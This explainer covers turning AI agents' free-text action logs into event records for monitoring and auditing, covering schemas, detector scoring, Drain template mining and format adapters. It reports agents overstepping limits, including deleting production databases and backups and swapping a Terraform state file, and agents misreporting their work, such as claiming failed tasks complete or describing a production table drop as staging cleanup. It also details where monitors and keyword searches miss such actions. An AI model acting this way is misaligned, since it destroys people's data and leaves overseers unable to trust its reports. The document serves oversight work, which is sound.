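# Turning AI agents' free-text action logs into event records, and auditing them

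## What an agent's log contains and why free text is hard to monitor

An AI agent uses a language model to work on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Agents write and deploy software, handle customer accounts and manage servers. Each run leaves a log, part of which software fills with fixed fields such as times and identifiers. The rest is free text: the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it wrote, the tools' output and the model's account of its work.

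To count agents' actions, or to raise an alert on one kind of action, people first have to convert this text into event records, which are structured entries that each describe one action in the same fields. Most errors in the conversion are harmless, but the actions people most want to find, such as the deletion of customer data, are very rare, so a few errors can hide a large share of them. Agents also do more than they used to. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

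### How a run becomes a log

A run begins with an instruction from a person or another program. The runtime, the software wrapped around the model, passes the instruction to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a message, which may contain a tool call consisting of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. The runtime executes the call, adds the tool's output to the text so far and passes all of it back to the model, which generates its next message. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe loops that range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, some with sub-agents, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. These loops end when the agent judges the task complete or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The transcript is the ordered text of the whole run.

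When an agent deletes data from a database, the model only writes text requesting the deletion, and the runtime carries it out. A log can therefore contain both what the model wrote about an action and the runtime's separate record of executing it.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields that each span, the record of one operation, should contain. The span for a model call contains the model's name, the number of input and output tokens (word pieces), and the reason the model stopped. The span for a tool execution contains the tool's name, an identifier for the call, and an error type if the call failed. In the specification's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a tool named get_weather with the location "Paris", and the tool's response, "rainy, 57°F", has the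 same identifier as the call, so a reader can match the request to its result.

All the message text in that example is optional, though. The defaults leave out instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results, which are bulky and often sensitive. A runtime that follows the defaults will record that an agent called a database tool at 14:02 and that the call returned no error. It will not record the SQL. (These conventions were still in development in April 2026, and a notice titled OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now sends readers to a separate repository, so the details may have moved on.)

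*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. The logging framework determines the span types, the model identifiers and the parent links that show which operation triggered which. User questions, retrieved documents and model messages have no fixed form, because their content depends on the task. The survey also found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. A log may therefore record a deletion in full without showing whether anyone had allowed it.

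Agent logs are hard to monitor because almost all the useful information is in the free text. For example, an agent that drops a scratch table and one that drops a customer table produce spans of the same type, with the same tool name and probably a similar duration.

### Statement, command and effect

In an invented example, an operations agent logs 1,000,000 actions in a month, where an action is one thing the agent did to a system outside the model, such as running a command or sending a message. Fifty of these are high-stakes actions, meaning that their harm would be large or hard to reverse. One of the fifty has the log message "Tidied up staging, removed the old tables". Staging is the copy of a system where engineers try out changes before customers see them. But the agent had connected to the live database several steps earlier, and the command it ran was `DROP TABLE customers`, which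 deleted the records of real customers.

The message is a statement of what the agent said it did. The SQL is the command, as the runtime recorded it. The effect is the change in the target system, here the loss of a live table. The statement is wrong about where the agent acted and vague about what it did. The command is exact, but it doesn't show by itself whether it ran on the live database or a staging one. The effect appears in the agent's log only if the agent or someone else queried the database afterwards.

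Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers with the preceding conversation and tool records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. This is not a rate of outright falsehoods, because some of the claims only go further than the evidence. In another part of the study, an agent pushed a fix and then reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for the previous version, which was still running.

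Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 claims, under 4%, misreported whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. That share may understate the problem, because the sample includes only claims that users challenged, and a failed fix is much easier for users to notice than a deletion nobody requested.

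An accurate report can still omit important information. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares how well the same observer could answer identical questions about 37 tasks from the recorded execution and from the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The observer scored 40.7 percentage points lower with the instructions and reports.

The runtime's record of a command is more trustworthy, but it does not show whether the command had its intended effect. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) gave agents running on seven models two tasks in a live multi-site storage service: copy a file to a named site, or delete a file everywhere. A separate program checked the storage every three seconds until a 30-second deadline. With no fault injected, 23 of 56 copying tasks missed the deadline. Agents reported 21 of those 23 as complete, and a monitor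 that checked only for failed calls and health alarms passed 14. Some models had supplied a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but moved nothing. Deletion failed in 16 of 56 trials. The call-and-health monitor passed 11 of the 16, and even a direct check of the storage at the time of the agent's report passed 9. These rates come from one service and two tasks and will not carry over to others, but the same kind of failure can occur wherever a system can accept a request without fulfilling it.

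In the same experiment, a language model judged each copying task from the transcript alone. It approved none of the 23 failures, but it also did not approve 20 of the 33 successes, in four cases because its output was unreadable. A cautious reader of transcripts has much the same problem, because the text often contains too little information to tell whether a task succeeded.

Sometimes an agent does check the system's state, but its observation is true only briefly. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a stress test in which an outside process re-applied a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved, each time after a test write succeeded before the fault was re-applied.

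*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes a similar, real incident from February 2026. Its author, alexeyondata, who owns an online course platform, had set a coding agent to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent announced that it would use `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler". The owner read the announcement as it appeared and let the agent go ahead because the plan sounded logical. Terraform creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a state file, which lists the resources it manages. Without the owner noticing, the agent had replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live platform. The command destroyed the production database, the network and the servers, and the cloud provider needed about a day to restore the data. The recorded command would have been the same if it had removed only the duplicates.

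Two months later the founder of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, described a similar loss. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an agent working in the staging environment deleted the production database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider. The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model produced that explanation after the fact in answer to a question, and the explanation deserves no more trust than an agent's other statements.

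*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reasonably recommends treating a model's report on its own work as diagnostic evidence, but not as the only authority where trusted runtime events can establish the same thing. This rule needs a further step for the effects of an agent's actions, because runtime events may not establish those either, and the evidence has to come from the target system.

### Why a keyword search fails

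Searching the agent's messages for "delete", "drop" and "destroy" misses the dropped table, because the agent wrote "tidied" and "removed". Adding "removed" to the search finds the entry, but also returns every comment, blank line and unused import removed that month. Anyone narrowing those results would reasonably exclude staging first, which would hide the entry again because it contains the word "staging".

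Searching the commands works better on this entry, because the command contains `DROP TABLE`. But the same search also matches every time the agent clears a scratch table, and the text that distinguishes the two cases, the connection to the live database, is in a different entry several steps away. If the agent had put the same SQL into a script and run `python cleanup.py`, the command line would not contain `DROP`. Under OpenTelemetry's defaults, the log would have no command text to search.

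Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They suspected that some agents were doing badly on a set of computer-security exercises because the agents refused certain steps, so they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search returned a few refusals. When the researchers read transcripts themselves, they found that models refused in varied language, that the wording differed across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. A word list tuned on one model can therefore stop working when the company switches to the next one.

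The standard alternative for conventional software is to flag unusual log patterns. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, judge this inadequate for failures specific to agents and point out that a task can run to completion without succeeding. The `DROP TABLE` in the example ran normally and returned no error, so nothing unusual happened at the database level.

### Parsers, detectors and how to score them

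The other approach is to convert the raw log, meaning the log as first written, into event records and then search those. A parser, which can be a set of rules or a language model, does the conversion. From the entry above, a good parser would produce a record with the action "delete table", the target "customers" and the environment "production", plus a pointer to the raw log lines it came from. A detector, which is a rule or model, then reads the records and raises alerts, for instance on every table deletion in production.

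The detector uses only the parser's output. If the agent wrongly reports that a deletion was in staging and the parser records it that way, the production rule will not fire, however carefully it was written.

A detector's recall is the share of real cases it finds, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are real cases. Suppose that in the invented month the detector catches 40 of the 50 high-stakes actions and also flags one in every thousand of the 999,950 others. Its recall is 80%. It raises about 1,040 alerts, of which 40 are real, so its precision is just under 4%.

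Precision is very low even with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, because the actions the detector is looking for are so rare. Their base rate, meaning their share of all actions, is 50 in 1,000,000, or one in 20,000. Ordinary actions are so numerous that false alarms on a tiny fraction of them far outnumber the real cases. The low base rate also makes accuracy useless as a score, since a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.995% of the agent's actions correctly.

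The same two measures apply to a parser. The first is the share of real table deletions that it recorded as table deletions, and the second is the share of its recorded table deletions that were real.

### Watching live and auditing later

Dubois and colleagues note that automated checks on logs can run while the agent works or after it finishes. The record must meet different requirements in each case.

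A live monitor is meant to stop an action or limit the damage. At PocketOS the whole deletion took nine seconds, so preventing a loss like that means checking the command before the runtime executes it. The monitor needs the full arguments, the target and the current environment at that moment, and it cannot use the command's effect, which has not happened yet. It also has to raise few alerts, because each one either halts the agent or interrupts a person. The 1,040 alerts in the invented month come to about 35 a day. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security operations centres, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss the important ones.

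An audit works on existing logs, sometimes very large archives, as in the 2026 investigations. It comes too late to prevent a table from being deleted, but it can wait to see an action's effect and compare the agent's log with the database's own records, provided that their identifiers and clocks match. It can also tolerate far more false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues use database deletion by a coding agent as their example of a rare event, and advise designing the search to miss as little as possible, since people can easily check the few hits by hand. Reading 1,040 alerts would take perhaps a few days, which most companies would accept in order to find 40 serious actions, but the auditor's larger problem is the ten that the detector missed.

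Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive for a large deployment, and that much of the data is held by different companies that do not share it. They advise capturing less detail overall and watching high-stakes deployments more closely. This is sound advice for live monitoring, but it makes later auditing harder, because nobody can recover a step that the runtime did not record, and it is hard to know in advance which steps will matter. In the invented example, the connection to the live database was a routine line that such a policy might well drop. Without that line, the `DROP TABLE` several steps later looks like ordinary cleanup.

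## Deciding what an event record must hold

A schema is the list of fields a record has and the values each field may take. It works better to derive the schema from the questions an auditor will ask than to keep whatever fields the logging software already writes. Keeping those fields is easiest, but for agents they are tool names, token counts and durations, which an auditor couldn't use to find, for example, that an agent had dropped a customer table.

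An auditor looking at an action usually wants to know who did it and on whose authority, what they did and to what, how it turned out, and whether anyone can undo it. Turning those questions into fields takes four steps.

1. Write each question as a search that someone will actually run, such as "deletions of production data last month that no person approved".
2. Give every condition in the search its own field. This search needs the action type, the kind of data, the environment, the time and the approval.
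3. For each field, list the allowed values and the place the evidence for them will come from, which may be outside the agent's log.
4. Write a few real incidents as records by hand and run the searches on them. If a search misses an incident, the schema lacks a field or defines one badly.

The fourth step catches schema mistakes that look harmless. At PocketOS, the agent was working in staging when it deleted the production database. If the schema defines "environment" as the place where the agent was working, the search above misses that incident, so the field has to describe the target of the action.

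### The fields

To show who acted, a record must identify the agent, its version, the model it ran on and the run in which the action happened. The agent's identifier should stay the same across restarts, or one agent will look like many. Rahman (2026) argues in *CSTS*, a paper on conventional security logs, that existing standards make field names consistent across products, but each company must still work out which records refer to the same user, machine or program.

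Authority needs three fields because the word can refer to who asked for the work, what the agent's login allowed, or whether a person approved the particular action. In the running example, an engineer asked the agent to clear old tables from staging. The agent's login also let it drop tables in the live database, and nobody approved the drop it made there. A single field reading "authorised: yes" would be accurate for the login but not for the request. Wang and colleagues point out that when a log omits permissions, later processing can only infer them. A parser should not infer approval from a command's success, which shows only that the login allowed it.

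The action needs a type. The target needs a name, a kind (customer data, scratch data, access rights) and an environment. The result needs a status and a separate note of whether anyone checked the effect.

Whether anyone can undo an action depends mostly on the target system. The course platform got its database back, but PocketOS lost its backups in the same call that deleted its database. The record's reversibility value has to come from a list of what the company backs up and for how long, and for many actions it will be "unknown".

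The remaining fields describe the record and its evidence:

- The parent event is the event that caused this one, such as the script that ran a command or the agent that delegated the task. It can be hard to fill. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe an IBM system in which each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining several logs.
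- The pointer to the raw log often needs several entries. For the dropped table it must cover both the command and the earlier line that connected to the live database.
- The agent's statement belongs in a separate field, so that it cannot overwrite better evidence.
- The parser version shows which rules or model produced the record. Without it, nobody can tell a rise in deletions from a change in the parser. The version of the source format belongs here too. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider.
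- Confidence is the parser's estimate that a value is right. It is more useful for each important field than for the whole record, because a parser can be sure of the verb and unsure of the environment.

### Building the list of action types

A list of action types is detailed enough when it separates any two actions that an auditor would treat differently. Deleting one row and dropping a whole table need separate types, since deleting a row is daily work. Dropping a table through SQL and dropping it through an admin console can share a type, because the type should describe what happened to the target, regardless of the tool the agent used.

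Existing lists are often too coarse for this. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard for security logs. Its list of actions on data stores, reproduced in lmodel's *DatastoreActivityActivityIdEnum*, has ten values, from "Read" to "Decrypt". "Delete" means removing specific data records, and the list has no value for dropping a whole table, so a parser would have to give both actions the same type.

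A very long list of event types also causes problems, because each type has fewer examples to test the parser on and more near-synonyms that the parser can mix up. Two levels are a good compromise, with perhaps a dozen verbs (create, read, update, delete, send, pay, change access and so on) and a few subtypes for each. A parser that cannot determine whether a command dropped or emptied a table can still record "delete" and leave the subtype blank.

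How serious an action is depends on more than its verb. Dropping a scratch table is routine, but dropping a customer table may be a major incident. Reading a file of production passwords may be as serious as a deletion. Severity should therefore come from a written rule that combines the action type with the target's kind, its environment and whether anyone can undo the change. If a parser assigns "low" or "high" directly, nobody can later see why, and changing the policy means parsing the whole archive again.

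One command can also produce several events. The `terraform destroy` on the course platform is one example. A workable rule is one record for each change that a person could approve or undo separately. By this rule, a single `DELETE` that removes 40,000 rows is one record with a count of 40,000. The following line needs two:

`pg_dump -t customers shop > customers.sql && psql shop -c "DROP TABLE customers"`

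The first half of the shell command saves a copy of the table, and the second half, the deletion, runs only if the first succeeds. A single record for the whole command would not show whether the backup or the deletion failed.

The agent's message, the command and the tool's output may also all describe the same deletion, and a parser that writes a record for each will count it three times. The total of 1,000,000 actions in the invented month is meaningful only if the parser uses the same rule throughout for what counts as one action.

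### Attempted, blocked and completed actions

The status field needs at least four values. "Attempted" means the agent issued the command and the log does not show what happened next. "Blocked" means a person or a control stopped the command before it ran. "Failed" means the command ran and returned an error, and "completed" means it ran without an error.

A blocked deletion did no damage, so counting it as completed exaggerates the harm. Leaving it out is worse, because an owner would want to know that an agent tried thirty times to delete production data. Even a completed call may have had no effect. In the storage experiment of Orzechowski and colleagues, the service accepted calls and then moved nothing. A separate effect field, with the values "confirmed", "contradicted" and "not checked", keeps readers from taking a successful return code as proof that the action took effect.

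OCSF handles part of this well. *API Activity* lists separate fields for the activity, the decision of a security control (allowed, denied, observed or modified) and the status (success or failure). A deletion that the policy allowed but the database refused would be recorded as "Delete", "Allowed", "Failure".

In a newer format for agents, the outcome "success" has two meanings. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines it as an action that completed as intended, but in records written before an action runs, it means only that the action had permission to proceed. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif expects one record before and one after every action that changes an outside system. A search for successes that ignores the record's phase field will count each completed action twice and include actions that got permission and then failed.

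### Unresolved records

Some log entries do not contain enough information to classify. If the log has `python cleanup.py` but not the script's contents, the action could be anything from deleting temporary files to dropping the customer table. The parser needs a way to mark such entries as unclassifiable, and must not label them "routine" by default.

Suppose the parser cannot classify 20,000 of the 1,000,000 actions in the invented month, including 10 of the 50 high-stakes ones. If it labels them all routine, no detector that uses the records can find more than 40 of the 50, and the monthly figures will not show that anything is wrong. If it marks them unresolved, one in 2,000 of the unresolved actions is high-stakes, ten times the rate in the whole log. Reviewers won't read all 20,000, but they can start with the runs that had write access to production and sample the rest.

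OCSF's class for API calls, as Tenzir documents it, is a useful precedent because it has separate values for "Unknown" and "Other". "Other" means that the source's own label has no match on the class's list. An unknown action needs more evidence, while an "other" action may need a new entry on the list.

Neither "Other" nor "Unknown" is safe to ignore. MongoDB's *OCSF Schema Audit Messages* maps the database's own audit events to OCSF. It lists updates to a user or a role as "Other", and `directAuthMutation`, an event in the class for account changes, as "Unknown". A detector that skipped these two values would miss changes to access rights, which are among the actions an auditor most wants to see.

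A single field can be unresolved too. If the logging system had dropped the line recording the connection to the live database, the parser could still record the deletion of a table called "customers", with the environment unresolved. A detector looking for production deletions should treat that record as a possible production deletion until someone checks it. This will raise more false alarms, and a parser that leaves too much unresolved will produce more alarms than reviewers can check, so the share of unresolved records is worth tracking from the start.

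### What existing formats cover

Three published formats are plausible starting points. One is OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, still in development in May 2026 according to Greptime.

OCSF is more mature, but its designers built it for security logs in general. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a profile (an optional set of extra fields) for AI operations. As lmodel's *AiOperationProfile* shows, this profile adds two objects, one for the model and one for the context of its messages. Neither is a field for the agent's authority over the target.

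Sharif's draft is the only one of the three written specifically as an audit trail for agents. It links each record to the one before so that later changes are detectable (see the section on designing logs). It is only an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The text gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, but the IETF's tracker listed no intended status for the first version, from March 2026. The second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

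| Question | OpenTelemetry tool span | OCSF API Activity, from Tenzir | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | No field on the span itself | Actor, required | Agent and version, required |
| On whose authority? | No field | The user or role; no field for the request | Optional login method; optional policy reference on decisions |
| What was the action? | "execute_tool" for every tool, plus the tool's name | Create, read, update, delete, unknown or other | "tool_call" for every tool, plus the tool's name |
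| To what? | Only in the optional arguments | Affected resources, recommended | Only a hash of the arguments |
| With what result? | Error type if it failed; optional output | Status, recommended | Outcome and phase, required |
| Can anyone undo it? | No field | No field | No field |
| Where is the raw text? | Optional, on the span or stored elsewhere | Optional field | In a separate system, if anyone keeps it |

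The draft's most serious gap for this purpose is that its audit records keep only a short hash of the tool's arguments. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records to protect privacy. An auditor can check a known command against the hash, but can only identify an unknown one by testing guesses. Despite its name, the draft's parent field holds the identifier of the preceding record in the session, so it gives the order of events but not their causes.

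OpenTelemetry handles raw text better. It recommends that production systems store the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it on the span. The documentation page still listed a shared format for those references as future work.

OCSF is probably the best base for a company that already uses it for security logs, because it has dedicated fields for the actor, the target and the result. The company would have to add more specific action types and fields for the request, the approval, the effect and whether the action is reversible.

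### Same format, different meaning

Adopting one format does not make records comparable. Wang and colleagues found that current methods for normalising agent logs make records uniform in structure more reliably than in meaning. Each source needs its own mapping into the shared format, and whoever writes the mapping decides what counts as, say, an "action", so two records of the same type may describe different things.

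OCSF's type 600301 is used inconsistently. Officially it means a call that creates something, and HexDocs' *OCSF.Activity* lists the same meaning for version 1.8.0. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, a guide to logging agents from a software-security non-profit, gives that type to an agent's `SELECT` query, which only reads data, and labels it "Agent Tool Use". The guide also uses the type when one agent delegates a task to another. MongoDB uses it for a check on whether a user may create something. A search for creations across logs that follow the OWASP guide and logs from MongoDB would return agents' reads mixed with permission checks.

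A search for deletions would work even less well. If an agent dropped a table through the tool in OWASP's example, and the mapping treated it like the `SELECT`, the record would again have the "create" type, and the SQL itself would be in a section for unmapped data. MongoDB records a dropped collection, its equivalent of a table, as a deletion under identity and access management, although OCSF has a class for data stores, described in Tenzir's *Datastore Activity*. An auditor who searched the data store class for deletions would find neither event.

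Field names cause the same trouble. In Sharif's draft, "outcome" is the result of one action. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes an agent-monitoring platform in which an "outcome" event records whether the agent got the whole task right. An agent can complete every action and still fail the task, so adding up the successes from both would produce a meaningless number.

Rahman's work suggests that this problem also affects detectors. In tests on conventional security data, matching the fields kept a detector running in a new environment, but some of the statistics it relied on changed meaning there. The practical defence is to define every value, with an example that fits and one that does not, and to keep the source's original label beside the new one. The next step is to run the same few dozen actions through every agent framework in use and compare the records.

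### The table deletion as a record

Here is the deletion from the running example as a full record, with the source of each value.

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | ev-88213 | Parser |
| Time | 2026-10-14, 14:02:11 UTC | Runtime |
| Agent and version | ops-agent-3, version 2.1 | Runtime |
| Model | model-a | Runtime |
| Run | run-5581 | Runtime |
| Requested by | Duty engineer: "clear old tables from staging" | First instruction in the run |
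| Login | db_admin, may drop production tables | Database's permission list |
| Approved by | No approval found | Search of the run |
| Action type | Delete: drop table | Command |
| Target | Table "customers", database "shop" | Command and connection line |
| Kind of target | Customer data | Company's data inventory |
| Environment | Production | Connection line |
| Status | Completed | Tool output, no error |
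| Effect | Not checked | No later query in the log |
| Can anyone undo it? | Unknown | No backup record consulted |
| Severity | High | Severity rules, version 4 |
| Parent event | ev-88190, start of the cleanup task | Runtime |
| Raw log | run-5581.log, lines 212, 241–243 | Parser |
| Agent's statement | "Tidied up staging, removed the old tables" | Agent's message |
| Parser and schema version | Parser 1.4, schema 3 | Parser |
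| Confidence | Action 0.99, environment 0.93 | Parser |

The agent's log supplies only some of these values. The permissions, the kind of data and the state of the backups come from other systems, so a parser that reads only the transcript would have to leave them unresolved. Even though the table is gone, the effect stays "not checked" until someone compares the record with the database's own log.

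Keeping the agent's statement beside the environment also lets an auditor search for every deletion in production that the agent described as happening in staging.

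## Converting logs with rules, templates and format adapters

Fixed rules can fill most of a record like the one above without a language model. A rule-based parser goes through roughly the same six steps whatever the log's format. For the dropped customer table, they are:

1. Split the log into entries. Many agent runtimes write JSONL, a format with one structured entry per line, which makes this easy. In plain-text logs, a single SQL statement or error message can run over several lines.
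2. Identify each entry's type. Line 241 is a tool call, line 242 is the tool's output and line 243 is the agent's message.
3. Extract the arguments. The call contains the tool's name and the SQL, and the SQL contains the verb `DROP TABLE` and the name `customers`.
4. Resolve names to real objects. Staging and production may both have a table called "customers", so the parser has to find the connection that was open at line 241. The agent opened it at line 212, to the live database.
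5. Link related entries. The call and its output have the same identifier, and the runtime's parent field ties both to the cleanup task.
6. Validate the record against the schema. Required fields need values, the values must be on the allowed lists, and the parent event must exist.

A database can do part of the last two steps. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (Khanal and Narayan, 2026) splits each entry in a conventional software log into a message template, typed parameters and a time. It stores these in linked tables with key constraints, which can, for example, prevent an event from being assigned to a run that doesn't exist.

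Validation catches malformed records but not false ones. If the parser had missed line 212 and taken "staging" from the agent's message, the record would have passed every check. Step 4 therefore needs the most testing. It is also the hardest to write, because the parser has to track connections, working directories and variables across many entries.

### Mining templates with Drain

Runtimes label their own entries, but the text inside a tool's output often has no labels, and neither do many logs from the databases and servers that agents act on. Programs print most of this text from fixed statements in their code, so one statement may produce thousands of lines that differ only in a row number or a table name. A template is the fixed part of such a message, with wildcards in place of the changing parts. Template mining recovers templates from the lines alone.

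The standard method is Drain, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed for conventional software logs. They argued that writing patterns by hand had become impractical because a large service could log 120 to 200 million lines an hour and its developers might add hundreds of logging statements a month.

Drain processes each line as it arrives. It first removes values, such as IP addresses, that match a few simple patterns supplied by the user. It then counts the line's tokens (words separated by spaces) and compares the line only with templates that have the same number of tokens.

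Next, Drain follows the line's opening words down a tree of fixed depth. At depth 3 it uses only the first word, and at depth 4 the first two. Words that contain a digit share one wildcard branch, so that lines like "120 bytes received" do not create a new branch for every number. Each path ends in a short list of templates. Drain compares the line with each of them, position by position:

`similarity = positions with the same word / number of words`

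If the best-scoring template's score reaches a threshold, the line joins that template, and any position where the two differ becomes a wildcard. Otherwise the line starts a new template.

Here is Drain on five invented lines from a database tool, at depth 3 and with two different thresholds.

| Line | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `Connected to shop as db_admin` | New template | New template |
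| 2. `Deleted row 4411 from orders` | New template | New template |
| 3. `Deleted row 4412 from orders` | Scores 0.8 and joins line 2: `Deleted row * from orders` | Scores 0.8 and joins line 2: `Deleted row * from orders` |
| 4. `Deleted table scratch_9 from shop` | Scores 0.4, new template | Scores 0.4 and joins lines 2 and 3: `Deleted * * from *` |
| 5. `Deleted table customers from shop` | Scores 0.8 and joins line 4: `Deleted table * from shop` | Scores 0.4 and joins lines 2 to 4: `Deleted * * from *` |

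All five lines have five words, so length doesn't separate them. Line 1 takes the "Connected" branch and the others take the "Deleted" branch. Line 4 matches `Deleted row * from orders` in only two of five positions, because a wildcard counts as a mismatch. That score of 0.4 is below a threshold of 0.5, so row deletions and table deletions keep separate templates. A threshold of 0.4 would merge them and treat the word "table" as a changing value, like a row number. A threshold of 0.9 would be too strict and give every deleted row its own template.

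Pinjia He and colleagues chose Drain's settings separately for each log. The two kinds of deletion would merge under the settings for a supercomputer's log (depth 3, threshold 0.3) but stay separate under those for a distributed file system's log (depth 3, threshold 0.5). Drain scored 0.99 out of 1 for grouping accuracy on both logs, so a good score doesn't show that the settings suit an auditor.

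The similarity score causes this problem by giving every word the same weight. A deeper tree helps, because at depth 4 the parser branches on the second word and separates "row" from "table". But it would also give "Dropped customers from shop" and "Dropped orders from shop" separate templates. *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (2018) describes a successor of the same name that needs no preset parameters and was the most accurate parser on all 11 logs in its tests, but it still has no information about which distinctions matter to an auditor.

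A person can check that fairly cheaply. The supercomputer log has 4.7 million lines but only 376 event types, and someone could read 376 templates in an afternoon and split any that mix two kinds of deletion. They should also make sure that the parser keeps the wildcard values. Even at the better threshold, the scratch table and the customer table share a template, and only the value in the third position tells them apart. (What merged templates do to a detector is the subject of a later section.)

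Drain's other assumption, that messages open with fixed words, often fails. In *Plug it and Play on Logs* (2025), Drain's grouping accuracy was 1.00 on logs from the Apache web server but 0.69 on Linux logs. Drain also has trouble with rare messages, which *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, lists among the limits of traditional parsers. If a message appears only once, Drain cannot identify which words would change the next time, and the actions an auditor most wants to find may well appear only once.

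Having the source code removes much of the guesswork in finding templates. *LLM-SrcLog* (2025) extracts templates from the code in advance, then matches incoming log lines against them with regular expressions. Its templates were more accurate than Drain's.

But an agent's own sentences don't come from logging statements. Given "Tidied up staging, removed the old tables", Drain would store the whole sentence as a template. If the agent wrote "Removed old staging tables" the next day, Drain would never compare the two, because one has seven words and the other four. A month of agent messages could produce nearly as many templates as messages. Drain is still worth running on tool outputs and on the target systems' logs, which an auditor needs anyway to confirm an action's effect.

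### Adapters for agent formats

Each agent runtime labels its log entries differently. An adapter is a small program that maps one runtime's format to a common one.

In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) wrote adapters for 13 public datasets containing about 1.3 million agent runs in total. The adapters convert the runs to a common format in which every action is an API call, a piece of code or a message, and every observation is text or a web page. They took 4,892 lines of code. Converting from the common format to an agent framework took another 77 lines on average across three frameworks. The saving grows with the number of formats. Song and colleagues estimate that supporting 100 frameworks would take 489,200 lines with direct conversion and 12,592 through the common format. A company with several runtimes and several kinds of analysis would save effort in the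 same way.

Song and colleagues tested the format by training models on the converted runs, which improved average performance by about 20% over the untrained models. This is good evidence that the format works for training, but it doesn't show whether the adapters kept everything an auditor would need. Some of the design choices suit training better than auditing. For example, one automated check expects at least 80% of tool calls to come with an explanation in English, but an auditor would want to keep a run in which the agent deleted things without explaining why.

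The three action types also depend on the tool the agent used. A `DROP TABLE` sent through a database tool is an API call, but the same statement inside a Python script is code. After the adapter runs, another rule therefore has to read both and assign "delete: drop table".

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool with adapters for three formats: a customer-service benchmark, OpenAI's message format and chat logs from the VS Code editor. The adapters convert each run into a system prompt, a list of the available tools with their parameters, and an ordered list of messages. The tool definitions are worth keeping because a later reader may not otherwise know what an argument called `force` does. AgentPex then uses language models to extract rules from the prompt and check the run against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score,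 48 broke at least one procedural rule.

The most common breach, with 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. If an adapter had split each message into a text entry and a call entry without recording that they belonged together, nobody could have found any of these 449 instances.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) converts logs from several agent systems into numbered steps, with fields such as the agent, the tool and the tool's output. Automated checks can then compare one step with another. In one case an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, but a check that counted the options in the tool's response found a different number. *AgentRx* uses such checks to find the step at which a failed run became unrecoverable. On retail tasks, a language model picked the right step 43% of the time with the checks' results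 and 30% without them. Both versions used the same converted logs, so the gain came from the checks and is little evidence of the conversion's quality.

They also ran the system on 1,022 runs from another collection without changing its code, and report that a new agent system needs only an adapter. But steps differ in size between their sources. In one, a Microsoft system for handling cloud incidents, a step is an item in the troubleshooting guide and contains eight smaller steps on average. The median run there has 3 steps, against 36 in the retail tasks, but this difference mostly reflects how each source defines a step.

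### VCC and its compiler-style pipeline

Zhang and Agrawala (2026), in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*, treat an agent's log the way a compiler treats source code. Their program, VCC, works in four stages:

1. Lexing splits the JSONL file into typed records and discards those with no conversational content.
2. Parsing turns the records into typed blocks, such as a user message, a tool call or a tool result.
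3. Line assignment numbers every line of every block, once.
4. Lowering, the compiler term for translating into a simpler form, produces three views: the full text, a short summary of the session and a filtered view for searches.

All three views use the same line numbers, so a reader can go from any line of the summary to the full text behind it. A search for "customers" would return each match with its line numbers and a label for where it came from. An auditor can use the label to distinguish what the agent tried to do, in a tool call, from what it saw, in a tool result.

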